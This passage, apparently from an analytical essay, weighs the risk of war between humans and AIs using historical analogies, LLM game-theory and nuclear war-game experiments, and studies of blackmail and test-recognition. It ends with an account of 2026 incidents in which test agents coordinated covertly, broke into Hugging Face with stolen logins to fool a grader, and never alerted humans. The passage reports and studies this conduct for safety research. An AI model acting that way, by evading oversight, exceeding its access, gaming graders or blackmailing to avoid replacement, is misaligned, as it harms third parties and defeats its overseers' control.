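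Even without an explosion, the period of comparable power could be short. Suppose it starts when AIs have a quarter of humanity's military strength and ends when they have four times humanity's strength. Their strength must double four times in that period, which takes four years if it doubles every year and four months if it doubles every month. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that even "gradual" disempowerment may take only a handful of years.

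The shorter the period in which war could break out, the higher the yearly chance must be for war to be more likely than not. That threshold is about 3.4% a year if the period lasts twenty years, 16% if it lasts four years, and 75% if it lasts six months. Faster growth would also raise the yearly chance, since a side that is rapidly losing power has more reason to attack now. Slow growth gives both sides time to make deals and build institutions, which could push the yearly chance well below 3.4%. War is not the obvious result at either speed, and the danger may be greatest in between, when power shifts too fast for people to adapt but slowly enough for them to fight.

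Human resistance might also last for years after humans had lost any chance of winning. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that a much weaker group can still do a lot of damage, as insurgents do. Filan added that the more valuable things AIs own, the more there is for humans to destroy, unless the AIs are also much better at protecting them.

An AI of "comparable power" to humanity could also be much stronger in some abilities than in others. Assadi noted in January 2026 that the best AIs beat almost all professional programmers in competitions but couldn't yet fully replace junior developers, and had no hands for physical work. AIs have been catching up with people faster in programming than in physical work. An AI could therefore become extremely good at breaking into computers while it still needed people to repair power stations and make chips. It could then do humanity great harm, but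 it would be attacking the people who keep it running.

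## Cases from history and nature

Nobody has fought a war against AIs, so evidence about how one might start has to come from encounters in history and nature. Writers have compared AIs to rising states, conquistadors, slaves and a more capable species. Some of these comparisons make war look likely, while others make it look rare.

### Rising and ruling powers

The Greek historian Thucydides wrote that the growth of Athens's power, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, calls this pattern the Thucydides Trap. He searched standard histories of the past five hundred years for every case in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, his project's website, lists sixteen cases, twelve of which ended in war.

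Twelve of the sixteen cases in this record ended in war, which suggests a 75% chance of war if AIs are the rising power and humanity is the ruling one. A fair coin lands heads at least twelve times in sixteen tosses only about 4% of the time, so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Bargaining theory also gives a reason to expect war, since a declining side that can't trust its rival's promises may prefer to fight early.

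One of the four peaceful cases is Spain's challenge to Portugal. After Columbus's voyage of 1492, both kingdoms claimed the lands across the Atlantic. Spain asked the pope to arbitrate, and he drew a line about 320 miles west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal rejected it, so in 1494 the two agreed to move the line further west. Their treaty held even after it became clear that Spain had the better part of the Americas. The Belfer Center attributes the peace to the threat of excommunication, which could have undermined either king's legitimacy, and to the memory of an earlier war that had ended in stalemate. Neither kingdom had created the papacy to prevent such wars, so existing institutions can sometimes keep the peace without special planning, although humans and AIs have no comparable authority whose judgement both sides fear.

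Critics object mainly to Allison's choice of cases. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) points out that Allison never defines how far or how fast a power has to rise. Allison counts Germany's growing influence in Europe since the 1990s as a peaceful case, although Germany, Britain and France were allies, but he leaves out the United States taking over France's role in Indochina. His project is also considering fourteen more cases, seven of which ended in war. Including them would bring the total to 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63%, and a fair coin tossed 30 times would land heads at least 19 times about 10% of the time. Only one of the seven cases since 1950 led to war.

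Hanania also objects that Allison selected states that were already rivals. He compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar and using them to predict how often any two strong people will fight. Allison's count therefore covers only cases where the first two parts of the conflict claim, conflicting goals and comparable power, already hold. At most, it can show how often such rivals fight instead of settling.

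In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021), the political scientist Steve Chan names both wars and peaceful cases that were omitted. The wars include the Opium Wars and the Spanish-American War. The peaceful cases include Japan's economy overtaking those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's overtaking all four. Nobody knows what the percentage of wars would be if someone applied one clear rule to every case.

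Historians also dispute what some of the wars were about. Freedman (2017), reviewing Allison's *Destined for War*, argues that Athens was not growing much stronger before its war with Sparta and had mismanaged its alliances. He adds that the naval race between Britain and Germany was over before July 1914, when a dispute between Austria and Serbia led to the First World War. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) cites two classicists, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, who rejected the idea that Athens's rise made war inevitable. However, both Freedman and Chan mention Germany's fear of a rising Russia in 1914. If that fear mattered, Allison may have picked the wrong pair of rivals, but a shift in power still helped cause the war.

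Allison concedes that sixteen cases are too few to establish a law, but he has written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is more likely than not. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. It reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet Allison's criteria, so most must have had other causes.

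### Small forces that conquered empires

Allison's rising powers are already strong, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thinks an AI might not need to be strong to take over. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three small European forces that seized large parts of the world within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and recruited cities that resented Aztec rule. For the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and ruled through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons,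 but by 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards had experience of conquest, while the people they attacked repeatedly misjudged them. He concludes that an AI with few resources and only a modest advantage could take over the world in favourable circumstances.

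Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was more important. By some estimates, diseases from Europe and Africa killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor, which led to a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require a period of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading more history. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

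Kokotajlo's best answer to the readers is that plague played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso wanted only ports, so his case doesn't show that a small force could conquer a healthy empire. Kokotajlo also thinks the conquistadors rarely failed, which is doubtful. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile fought off Spain for most of the colonial period.

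The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru make sustained fighting seem more plausible. Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztecs, and Spain didn't fully control Peru until 1572. The conquests also show that a weak force can match a stronger opponent by recruiting the opponent's enemies. But about 99% of Cortés's final army was local, so an AI that followed his example would mostly be setting humans against humans. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which one human side has AI advisers that end up in charge.

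### Slave revolts

AIs are property under present law, so slavery is another obvious comparison, and writers have used it since the first robot stories. Slaves and owners had opposed interests for thousands of years, but long wars between them were rare. Nat Turner's revolt in Virginia in 1831 lasted about two days. Spartacus and his followers fought Rome for about two years before its army destroyed them. The main exception is Haiti, where enslaved people, who made up about nine-tenths of the population, rose against their French masters in 1791 and won independence in 1804.

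These revolts suggest that a conflict of interests leads to a long war only if the weaker side has the numbers and weapons to keep fighting, which slaves rarely had. Slavery also often ended without a decisive slave revolt. Britain's parliament abolished it in most of the empire in 1833, and in the United States it ended through a war between free states and slave states, although many former slaves fought in it. If people came to disagree violently about the treatment of AIs, humans might again do most of the fighting on both sides.

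The comparison between AIs and slaves is weakest on motives. Slaves wanted freedom whatever their owners did, but an AI's goals depend at least partly on how its makers train it. An AI could also multiply faster than any human population, so a small group of rebel AIs might grow quickly.

### Extinction and coexistence in nature

Humans have wiped out many species without fighting anything like a war. The dodo disappeared within about a century of Dutch sailors reaching Mauritius in 1598. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early 19th century, but after decades of hunting and forest clearance, the last one died in a zoo in 1914. In 1932 the Australian army did send soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging crops, but the soldiers gave up within weeks, and emus are still common in Australia.

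In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), the astrophysicist Chaisson thinks new forms of complexity are bound to emerge and may supplant humanity, just as people took precedence over plants and reptiles. If the comparison is right, humans should worry about losing their place or dying out, but not much about war.

Neanderthals may be a closer match because they were intelligent and made tools. They shared Europe with modern humans for thousands of years before dying out about 40,000 years ago. The two groups interbred, and researchers still disagree about whether competition, climate, disease or violence contributed most to the Neanderthals' extinction. Too few remains survive to show how often the two groups fought.

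Optimists can also draw on nature. They argue that species with different aims usually end up in one of three stable relationships:

- **Mutualism.** Both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, perhaps because the monkeys help them find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away.
- **Avoidance.** Staying apart costs less than fighting. Swimmers move away from jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them.
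- **Indifference.** One side hardly notices the other, as humans hardly notice most plankton.

On this view, only a small share of outcomes are catastrophic, and greater intelligence needn't change that. A superintelligence could kill us more easily, but it could also more easily avoid us or find ways to work with us.

Counting humans' relationships with other species can mislead, because most species have little that humans want. The danger from AI would come from competition for the same land and energy, and species living in forests that humans wanted to farm have often done badly. The count also favours survivors because it leaves out extinct species.

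Greater ability also does not cut the cost of every option by the same proportion. Suppose that avoiding a pest costs $1 a year and exterminating it costs $100 once. Over fifty years, avoidance is cheaper, and it remains cheaper if new technology cuts both costs to a tenth. But if technology cuts only the cost of extermination, to $10, extermination pays for itself after ten years.

These objections weaken the case for a good outcome more than they strengthen the case for war. Animals such as ants and chimpanzees sometimes fight neighbouring groups over territory for long periods, but such fights are mostly between groups of the same species that have similar abilities and want the same things. War with an AI would therefore be more likely if it resembled a rival chimpanzee group than if it resembled a farmer clearing a forest.

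### How few disputes become wars

Disputes between states give the strongest statistical case for peace. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The encyclopedia article *Militarized interstate dispute* puts the number at over 2,400. Allison's figure of 95 wars since 1816 comes from the same project, which makes about one war for every 25 disputes.

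This rate is approximate because several disputes can contribute to one war and researchers disagree about what to count. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, would remove 373 disputes from an earlier version of the data, almost 15% of the total. Removing that many from the 2,400 would raise the rate to 4.7%. Disputes also cover a wide range of events. For example, the American and British bombing of Iraq in the 1990s can count as a dispute but not a war.

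A dispute can end terribly for one side without becoming a war. *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* warns researchers not to ignore crises in which no soldiers died. Its examples include the Berlin Blockade and Germany's 1938 annexation of Austria, which lost its independence without a battle. A table of wars would count the annexation as peace, and it would count a quiet AI takeover the same way.

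Unequal states can also coexist for a long time. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, and the two countries have not fought since 1815, when Canada was still British. San Marino has survived for centuries, although Italy surrounds it. These examples are biased towards peace because they leave out weak states that no longer exist. Thucydides described how Athens besieged the small island of Melos when it refused to surrender, then killed its men and enslaved its women and children. Canada and San Marino also have human neighbours, trade with those neighbours, and have allies of their own. An AI might have none of these reasons for restraint.

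### Which cases to count

The probability of war depends heavily on which group of past cases we choose:

| What humans and AIs resemble | Cases | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's rising and ruling powers | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| The same, with the cases under consideration | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Cases in that larger group since 1950 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| States in a military dispute since 1816 | Over 2,400 | 95 | About 4% |

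Statisticians and philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. Any single event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and we can't tell from the frequencies which class to use. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, an article on rivalry between the United States and China, quotes Jenann Ismael's distinction between general probabilities, which apply to classes of events, and the probability of one particular event. It urges caution in inferring the second from the first.

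The first and last rows give opposite forecasts for the same AIs. War looks three times as likely as peace if AIs are treated as a rising power, but peace looks about 24 times as likely as war if humans and AIs are treated merely as two parties to a dispute.

The figures in these rows differ partly because they measure different things. Allison's figure is for whole rivalries, some of which lasted for decades, while the last row's is for single disputes. If each dispute has an independent 4% chance of becoming a war, a rivalry with 34 disputes has a 75% chance of war (1 − 0.96³⁴). So both figures could be right, and a forecaster would need to know how many serious disputes humans and AIs would have while both could still fight.

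The rest of the disagreement is about which cases most resemble AI. Rising powers seem a better match than states in general, because a rapid shift in power is one of the main reasons to expect trouble with AI. Each further requirement leaves fewer cases, and none would remain if we also required that the ruling power had built its rival and that the rival didn't need food.

### What has no precedent

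Several features of AI are missing from every case above, and they don't all make war more likely:

| What is new | Effect on the chance of war | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One side builds the other | Lowers it if training works | Sparta could not choose what Athens would want |
| AIs can copy themselves | Raises it | An AI with a backup risks less by fighting, and humans may never know whether they have won |
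| AIs run on their opponent's power stations and chips | Lowers it until they have their own | An early attack would damage what they depend on |
| Humans may learn to read an AI's intentions | Lowers it | AIs could prove that they would keep a promise |
| AIs don't need farmland or clean air | Raises it | A war that ruined both would cost them less |
| AIs may improve greatly within months | Could do either | Humans have more reason to attack early, but less time in which to do it |

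The last feature matters most for the figures from history, because a short period of comparable power leaves time for few disputes. With only three disputes, each with a 4% chance of becoming a war, the overall chance of war would be about 12%. For war to be more likely than not, each dispute would need about a 21% chance, roughly five times the historical rate. We can't infer from past disputes whether a very fast shift in power would make new ones that dangerous, because no great power has grown from weakness to dominance in a few months.

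## Experiments with current AI models

There are no historical examples of an AI bargaining with an opponent, but researchers can now create them. They give language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a role in a game or a simulated crisis and record their choices. The opponent is usually another model, and nothing real is at stake. These experiments bear mainly on the third part of the conflict claim, that parties with opposed goals would fight instead of settling.

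### Cooperation in repeated games

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. These are the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game divided by a thousand. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round, and the models were told what it was. Most of the models' opponents were simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

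The chance of the match ending determines whether cooperation pays. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, it lasts about ten rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth about 30. Defecting at once brings 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine that follow, or 14. The table compares these values with how often two of the models cooperated:

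| Chance of ending after each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting at once | Google's Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices followed the expected scores. OpenAI's model cooperated most when cooperation earned the fewest points, and it was eliminated because successful strategies were copied into the next phase of the tournament in greater numbers and unsuccessful ones were dropped. The AIs that survive competition may therefore be less trusting than the average AI that companies build. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now old, and their rule for making copies exaggerated small differences in score. In a tournament with models from three companies and only two simple programs, all three models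 cooperated in more than 90% of their moves.

A game that ends with the first attack models a surprise war more closely, since the victim can't retaliate. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play 320 such games, each model against copies of itself. In every round, a player could attack or do nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the worst outcome for a player was to be the only victim.

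| Version of the game | Games with an attack | Share of those in which more than one player attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 52% |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 21% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% | 78% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 65% |

Cooperation breaks down when players know that round ten is the last, because a player who attacks then has no future peace to lose. Both players should therefore expect an attack in round ten, which removes the reason to keep the peace in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Some models wrote out this argument, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end finished in the first round.

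Chupilkin counts any attack as a war, so his 65% does not estimate how often sustained fighting would break out. It also averages models that behaved very differently. Across all four versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 33% of games played by Anthropic's Sonnet. In two-player games of unknown length, Sonnet never attacked. GPT-5's reasoning was that attacking ruled out the worst result, while Sonnet's was that attacking would give up a long run of peaceful rounds. The rules ranked the results but did not assign them values, so both arguments are defensible.

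Exchanging messages reduced attacks, even though players did not have to keep their promises. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that a player who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, which would have removed the advantage of surprise.

### Escalation and compromise in simulated crises

Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games in *AI Arms and Influence*. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which a random accident built into the simulation turned into a full attack.

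Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of their choices.

The rules partly explain this, because the side that escalates further on a turn gains territory and the other side loses the same amount. Payne's players therefore had few of the shared gains from peace that make a deal possible in the bargaining model, and conceding mostly moved them closer to defeat.

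Models have proposed compromises when they could write their own answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend an option from a fixed list in each of 151 nuclear policy scenarios. The researchers later added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. The arms-control questions had offered only two choices, to cooperate or not. With the new option, 14 of 24 answers to these questions rejected both choices, and all 14 proposed cooperation on certain conditions. The sample is very small, but this is the closest any of these experiments comes to an AI suggesting a deal.

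The same models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about crises, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts whole games, which contained about 31 choices each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from rules that reward escalation and from opponents who also escalate.

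War games with older models had similar results. Rivera and colleagues tested several models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models* (2024). According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of them escalated at first, although peaceful actions remained more common. Neither Payne's study nor that of Jensen and colleagues had human players, so we can't conclude from them that models are more warlike than people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

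Deadlines made a large difference in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. Its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1000 is all-out nuclear war. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects, but Chupilkin's models also attacked more when they knew the end was coming. An AI that knows when its makers will replace it faces a deadline. If future AIs have goals that being replaced would frustrate, the effect of deadlines may be the finding that matters most to whether violent conflict is likely.

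### How much the wording matters

Game theory assumes that players rank the possible results and keep the same ranking when a question is rephrased, but current models often don't. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, in identical words but with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions about crises. For 24%, a model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes something milder. Nuclear options made up 31% of the answers when models were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, since countries' real nuclear policies differ.

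*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a stronger effect. Nine models advised a fictional country in the last round of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so launching them guaranteed victory. In a version where the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. Instructions that had nothing to do with the war thus greatly changed how often the model launched.

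In Japanese, the model often mentioned moral harm and human lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. But five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of the runs in every language. Since launching carried no penalty and the victims were imaginary, a high launch rate may only mean that a model plays games to win.

A model whose choices change with the language of its prompt is unlikely to fight a war that takes years of consistent planning. It is also an unreliable party to a treaty, because a promise it makes under one set of instructions may not hold under another. Future systems may be more consistent, but these experiments can't show whether they would be consistently peaceful.

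### When a model's goal clashes with its operator's

Anthropic tested the first part of the conflict claim, that goals conflict, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers gave 16 models from several companies jobs at fictional firms, with a goal to pursue and access to the firm's emails. In some versions the emails showed that the firm would soon replace the model, and in others that the firm now wanted something incompatible with the model's goal. According to Anthropic's summary, reprinted in part in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer showed some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. At the time, before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic knew of no such cases in real use.

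*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a related experiment with twelve models in simulated military settings. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

In Anthropic's experiment, some of the trouble came from goals that the operator had assigned. A conflict of goals can therefore arise even if the AI has no strange values of its own, because a model may keep following its original instructions after the people who wrote them have changed their minds. This is less dramatic than what most pessimists fear, but it may be harder to prevent, since organizations often change their minds.

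The results are much weaker evidence about war. A blackmailer hopes to get what it wants without a fight, and a model with access to some emails is far less powerful than the society around it. Anthropic also deliberately left the models few options besides failure and harm, and a test with no room for a deal can't show whether an AI would have accepted one.

To test the third part better, researchers could offer the model a deal, such as a guarantee that its successor will finish a share of the task, and vary the size of that share. If most models stopped resisting once the offer covered half the task, a bargaining range would exist in practice. If they resisted even very generous offers, Goldstein's argument that war is a serious risk would be stronger.

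Anthropic concluded that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The models did write out such reasoning, but this doesn't settle what caused their behaviour, because a model trained on thousands of thrillers can reproduce a blackmailer's reasoning as easily as his threats. Chupilkin, whose models also explained their choices, treats the explanations as text generated under instructions, not as access to a stable state of mind.

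### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is in a test. Anthropic examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

Such a gap can make tests greatly understate a danger. Suppose a model would blackmail someone in 55% of real cases and 6.5% of the cases it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Researchers would then observe blackmail in 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55%, or about 11% of their tests, which is about a fifth of the real rate. The problem gets worse as models get better at recognizing tests. It would be worst with an AI waiting for a chance to take over, because it would have the strongest reason to behave well while people were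 watching.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If its inbox contains both an executive's secret and the news that he plans to shut the model down, it may treat the situation as fiction and blackmail him because that is the obvious next step in the story. For these reasons, a model's behaviour in an artificial scenario, good or bad, is not a reliable guide to what it would do outside it.

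The results of the games may not carry over to real situations, because Payne and Alloui-Cros, Chupilkin and Touchent all told their models that they were playing a game. People who betray their friends in a board game don't usually do so in business, and we don't know how far the same is true of models.

### Whether text about hostile AI makes models hostile

If models sometimes imitate fictional villains, it may matter how many villains there are in the text they learn from. Companies first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to be helpful and safe. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a small model from scratch, varying only what the text contained about AI. They then asked each version what an AI should do in thousands of situations, such as when it could avoid a shutdown or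 gain resources. Each question had one acceptable answer and one harmful one. The table shows how often each version chose the harmful answer:

| What the model learned from | Situations like those in the extra text | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs that behave badly | 51% | 40% |
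| Ordinary text plus about 1% on AIs that behave well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each situation in the middle column, and a model could score well there by memorizing them. In the last column's situations, extra text about hostile AI made no difference, while extra text about helpful AI greatly reduced the number of harmful answers.

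Random guessing would give the harmful answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Ordinary text therefore seems to have left the model with only a weak tendency in either direction, while the text about helpful AI gave it a strong one.

After further training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version chose the harmful answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with text about helpful AI. The version with text about hostile AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But they also found that some ways of adding such text left a model worse even after the further training.

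These results give little support to the idea that film villains are making AI hostile. Tice and colleagues removed text mentioning characters such as HAL 9000, but also most other discussion of AI, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of fiction. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers rather than on taking actions.

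The benefit of training on text about helpful AI bears on the claim that violent conflict is likely unless people deliberately plan to avoid it. Adding 1% to the training text takes little effort compared with negotiating an international treaty. Companies might do it just because customers prefer well-behaved products, which would hardly count as deliberate planning to avoid a war.

### How people treat cooperative machines

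Even if AIs were willing to cooperate, humans might not be. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI. The players expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they cooperated less with it and took advantage of it more often.

The players expected cooperation and exploited it, so fear doesn't explain this behaviour. An innocent explanation is that cheating a program hurts nobody, since it has no use for money and can't take revenge. The AIs in the conflict claim would have a use for money and could take revenge, so people might treat them with more care.

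A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that Americans exploited a cooperative AI more than a cooperative person, while people in Japan treated the two about the same. This fits the Royal Society's impression that Japanese fiction more often portrays AI as a friend, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to conclude that fiction explains the result.

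The same study also cites evidence that machines can encourage cooperation in repeated games when people are unsure whether their partner is human. A law requiring AIs to identify themselves would have obvious benefits but might make people less cooperative.

Exploiting an AI in a game is very different from attacking it, and exploitation can coexist with peace, as in Salib and Goldstein's example of a right not to be deleted. The human behaviour in these experiments could therefore lead to an unfair peace as easily as to a war.

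## Incidents with AI agents and the human response

Nothing real was at stake in those experiments. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers without being asked to. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Hugging Face stores AI models and data for other developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

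The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and retrieve some secret text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible.

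Impossible tasks had caused trouble before. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software library asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. By the end of the month, some had also found a way onto the internet, and one OpenAI team had noticed. On June 27, staff linked a security alert to the hacking test but decided not to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the library. OpenAI took the library offline, erased the messages and resumed testing on July 7, although the people in charge of security hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

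The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

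Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, so instead of simply submitting it, they spent the following days looking for ways to fool the grader. As far as METR could establish, no such grader existed. OpenAI checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

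The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found working logins for Hugging Face that were already exposed on the internet. On July 11, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 agents took part altogether, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 21 as interested in helping other agents.

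Early on July 12, a large share of the agents in the attack stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Some of them noticed that their stolen logins no longer worked, and either told the others or waited for access to return. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until July 20.

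The evidence about motives is less solid than these numbers make it seem. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The account that the agents were only trying to pass a test may therefore be too charitable, but it agrees with what the victims saw. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

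### Cooperation without a government

Within three days, these agents were acting together against people's wishes. They had a place to leave messages but nothing like a government.

One agent took over another's notes and became a manager. While it was active, it gave out about a tenth of all assignments, and METR traced work done by 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents back to it. Agents could announce a "hold" or a "veto". One agent asked the others about emailing a real researcher to request private data, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation. The system often worked badly. Agents ignored holds and overwrote each other's files, and one gave others 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

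Some agents also gave up their chance of passing. To learn about the grader, the group needed agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or thought they had already disqualified themselves, and pressured those that hesitated. METR describes one agent that was reluctant to give up its remaining time but then reasoned that fairness to the others required it.

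There is a simpler explanation for this than loyalty among AIs. OpenAI had trained its models to divide work among copies of themselves and share the results. It believes they carried this habit over to a situation where nobody wanted it, and that training then rewarded them for it. Loyalty among AIs would be more worrying, because it would make humans and AIs more likely to form two separate sides.

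None of the agents told anyone outside the group about it. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Assadi argued against a general AI uprising on the grounds that any participant might report it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that all stayed silent would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. So either the chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents tended to decide alike, as copies of one model would. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task and others saw no way to do it, so their silence doesn't mean that they were keeping a secret from humans.

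Many agents recognized that the attack was wrong or outside their instructions. One refused to take part, but another expressed the more common attitude: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Breaches at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left them connected. The models therefore had some reason to think the companies they found were part of the exercise.

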